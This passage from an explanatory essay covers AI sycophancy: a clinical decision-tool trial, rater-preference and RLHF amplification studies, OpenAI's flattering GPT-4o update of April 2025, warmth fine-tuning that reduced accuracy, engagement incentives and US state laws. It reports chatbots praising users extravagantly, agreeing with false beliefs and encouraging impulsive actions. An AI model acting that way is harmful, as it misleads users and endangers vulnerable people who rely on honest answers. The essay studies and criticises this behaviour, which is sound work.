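As in the earlier study, experts who reviewed the records preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure didn't improve.

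Outcomes were similar despite better records partly because about 98 percent of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also mention that Penda already had high standards and that officers in the same clinic could share ideas. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and kept what they learned. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

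### Leaving the final decision to the user

Officers in the trial were free to overrule the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

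A rule that officers must obey red alerts would probably have corrected many of these choices, but it would also have forced them to act on the 42 bad alerts. AI Consult has only the record to work from, and it sometimes misjudges even that. One officer complained that it flagged injections after they had documented that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians need to be able to override the tool in cases like this.

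Letting users overrule an alert is of little use if they don't read it. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died in the first weeks of the earlier study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The screen didn't yet display red alerts reliably, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer had seen them.

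An unresolved alert can mean that the officer never saw it, closed it without reading it, or read it and had a good reason to disagree. Penda could tell these apart by asking officers who reject a red alert to choose a reason from a short list, such as "not available here" or "already done". Choosing a reason would take a few seconds per rejected alert, and Penda could use the answers to remove alerts that officers often reject for good reasons.

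## User satisfaction, engagement and the pull towards agreement

Penda's officers saw red alerts whether they liked them or not. But most people choose their own chatbot and can switch, so a developer may lose users if its product often corrects them. People's approval also shapes the model itself when they compare two answers, when a reward model learns from their choices, and when the company tests an update on some of its users.

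### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that people's ratings encourage sycophancy. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

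In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the short correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

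The experiment suggests that raters approve of a correction more if it explains the mistake. The percentages don't measure how often raters reward false agreement in ordinary work, because the researchers picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing reply, and the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception.

Newer evidence suggests that the raters' preference for agreement is weaker than it seemed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three data sets by how far they agreed with the user, and also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less.

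| Data set | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three data sets, the most common result was a tie. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement most where the user was right, as a developer would want. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because its raters, members of the public who vote on a chatbot's answers, clearly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred disagreement with such claims. The results therefore depend heavily on who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge.

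Even when the ratings are sensible, a reward model trained on them may wrongly learn that agreeing with users is good in general, if most users in the data are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the ratings but didn't train a model on them, so they couldn't test this.

### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard description of RLHF, in which the model is trained to earn higher rewards while staying close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

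Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20 percent of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62 percent of the time. By the formula that converts preferences into rewards, the agreeing answer then scores half a point more. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the odds of agreement after training are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times e^{0.5\beta}$$

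The model agrees 29 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 65 percent of the time with $\beta = 4$, although the raters' preference is the same. A model that never agreed with the claim before training still wouldn't, because training multiplies the initial probability of agreeing, which would be zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when a model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes.

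If a few agreeing answers score extremely well, strong training can make a model agree with users more often, even though corrections score higher on average.

The same mathematics predicts that training will reduce sycophancy when corrections earn higher rewards. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 itself became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and to adjust its feedback to the user's taste, during reinforcement learning. It was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

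Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, and prove that it changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. To apply it, a developer would need to know which of the users' claims are false, which is feasible for facts about helium but much less so for a family dispute. The penalty also only prevents an increase, so a model that agreed with a false claim 20 percent of the time before training could still agree as often afterwards.

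Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a grader that favoured the value and another with a grader that favoured its opposite. For all 20 values, the copy trained to favour the value wrongly agreed with users more often, but by an average of only 3 percentage points (39.9 compared with 36.9 percent). The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went both ways.

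### When approval outweighs correctness

Developers usually combine several rewards. In a hypothetical example, a user has a mistaken belief, and the model can either correct it or agree. The reward is correctness plus $w$ times approval, where $w$ is the weight the developer gives to pleasing the user.

| | Correctness | Approval | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1 | 0.5 | $1 + 0.5w$ |
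| Agreement | 0 | 0.8 | $0.8w$ |

Agreement earns more when $0.3w > 1$, which means when $w$ is above about 3.3. If the grader is unsure about the facts and gives the correction only 0.5 for correctness, agreement earns more once $w$ exceeds about 1.7. This threshold is lower because the developer has become worse at recognising a right answer, even though users like flattery no more than before. When someone asks for an opinion on a poem, there may be no points for correctness, and agreement then earns more at any positive $w$.

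A better correction has the opposite effect. If a clear explanation raises the correction's approval from 0.5 to 0.7, agreement doesn't win until $w$ reaches 10.

A company can, in effect, raise $w$ unintentionally by adding another reward based on users' reactions. OpenAI thinks something close to this happened to GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including to memory and to how training used feedback, and each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.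 OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the company's release checks measured sycophancy.

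The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its hands-on testing before the release didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had already opened a discussion channel about it. OpenAI released HH because users in the trial had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

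Complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it.

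The trial failed to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked HH and came back, and compliments can improve both figures even when undeserved. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked the update. Judging by the trial, many users probably enjoyed it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should filter out flattery that people tire of within a week, but it may not protect someone in a delusional spiral, who can be highly satisfied for months.

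### GPT-5 and the loyalty to GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the new model as less validating and more likely to push back against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February.

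Fortune (2026) reported that users were rebelling again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. According to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The real number could be several times higher, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

It's hard to tell from these complaints whether people missed GPT-4o's flattery or its warmth. If they mainly missed the warmth, OpenAI could have restored it without the flattery, provided the two can be separated in training.

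### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style affects accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies.

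The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions, both before and after this training. They also added remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the Earth is flat". The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors |
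|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical analyses, so the smaller differences between rows mean little. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract probably describes particular models and conditions, since the average without any added remark is lower.

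The researchers checked several other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

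The most informative check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't in itself make a model less accurate.

This is strong evidence that one common way of making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but weaker evidence that kindness and accuracy conflict. The researchers defined warmth to include "validating language", so the training may have taught the models to validate users' claims along with their feelings. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The prompt that asked GPT-6 Astra for both accuracy and warmth reduced its sycophancy without making it colder, which suggests the two can be combined.

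Making models colder or more stubborn would be a poor alternative. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore good evidence.

### Selectable personalities and user profiles

OpenAI lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This seems a reasonable way to serve people who want different things, if the setting changes only the tone. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm, without any training, could also reduce its accuracy. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

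If a "friendly" setting relies on similar instructions, it could have the same side effect. Many people who choose it may turn to a chatbot when they are sad, which is when the warm models in the study made the most additional errors. Companies should therefore test every personality for accuracy and sycophancy, not only the default.

The information a chatbot has about the user can matter as much as its tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message that invited undeserved agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the message. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the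 message.

The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how much real memory features increase sycophancy. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. A company could reduce the risk by leaving the profile out when a user asks about facts or wants criticism, but it would lose some of the personalisation that helps keep customers.

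### The commercial cost of "I don't know"

Users can also push companies to accept some hallucination. The economist Joshua Gans helped design All Day TA, an AI teaching assistant that relies heavily on a professor's course material and refuses questions that seem unrelated to the course. He points out that a model that only said the sky is blue would avoid hallucinations but be useless. A teaching assistant that refuses too often has the same problem, so he argues that the best error rate is above zero.

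Besides the scoring rule for abstention, a company has another reason to prefer guessing, because users see every refusal but notice only some errors. Suppose one assistant answers all of a student's 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another declines 20 and gets 4 of the other 80 wrong. If the student notices one error in five, the first assistant seems to have failed about twice and the second about 21 times.

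The second assistant gives up 14 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, which may well be true the night before an exam. But the student would probably rate the first assistant higher, and a company that trained its model on such ratings would teach it to guess. Showing users which answers later turned out to be wrong would make the comparison fairer, although few companies would want to draw attention to their mistakes.

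### Whether companies will discourage attachment

Osler also doubted that companies would be willing to discourage personal conversations. OpenAI's conduct in October 2025 supports her. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

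OpenAI says it tracks whether people return to ChatGPT because this shows that it is useful. This is partly true, since people return to a good dictionary too, but the return rate also counts someone who has stopped talking to friends the same as someone whose code now works. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, the users who return most often may include many who are doing badly.

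Users are unlikely to correct the pull towards agreement themselves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People also don't enjoy being made to think first, at least those who like demanding mental work.

Companies have reason to resist the pull towards agreement, because some customers have good reason to pay for accuracy. A programmer who is told that broken code is fine will discover the problem when it crashes, and a firm that relies on an overly favourable contract review may lose money. Penda, for instance, chose a tool that interrupts its staff and worked to get them to take notice of it. The incentive is weakest in personal conversations, where a user may never find out that the advice was bad.

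A company's incentive to keep users chatting also depends on how it charges. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay. One that charges a fixed monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it gains more from renewals than from long conversations, though it still benefits if users become too attached to cancel.

Bad publicity and lawsuits can outweigh good usage figures. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of its release, even though it had done well in the trial. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI has since added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents, and it retired GPT-4o despite the protests.

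Osler's doubt therefore seems too strong for the most dangerous conversations, where OpenAI has accepted some loss of engagement, but it fits ordinary attachment to ChatGPT much better. OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating when the harm became visible, then offered friendlier personalities when users complained. Nothing in its accounts suggests that it wants people to confide in ChatGPT less often.

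### What US states require

Regulation can discourage companies from putting engagement first. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, along with regular reminders to both adults and children that the companion isn't human.

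Dozens of state attorneys general addressed sycophancy more directly in December 2025, when they wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safeguards, including independent audits, and warned that inadequate protection might break existing state laws. Attorneys general can enforce those laws in court, though the letter itself created no new legal duty.

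Neither statute limits flattery, so a companion chatbot could give every required reminder and still tell the café owner to sign the lease.
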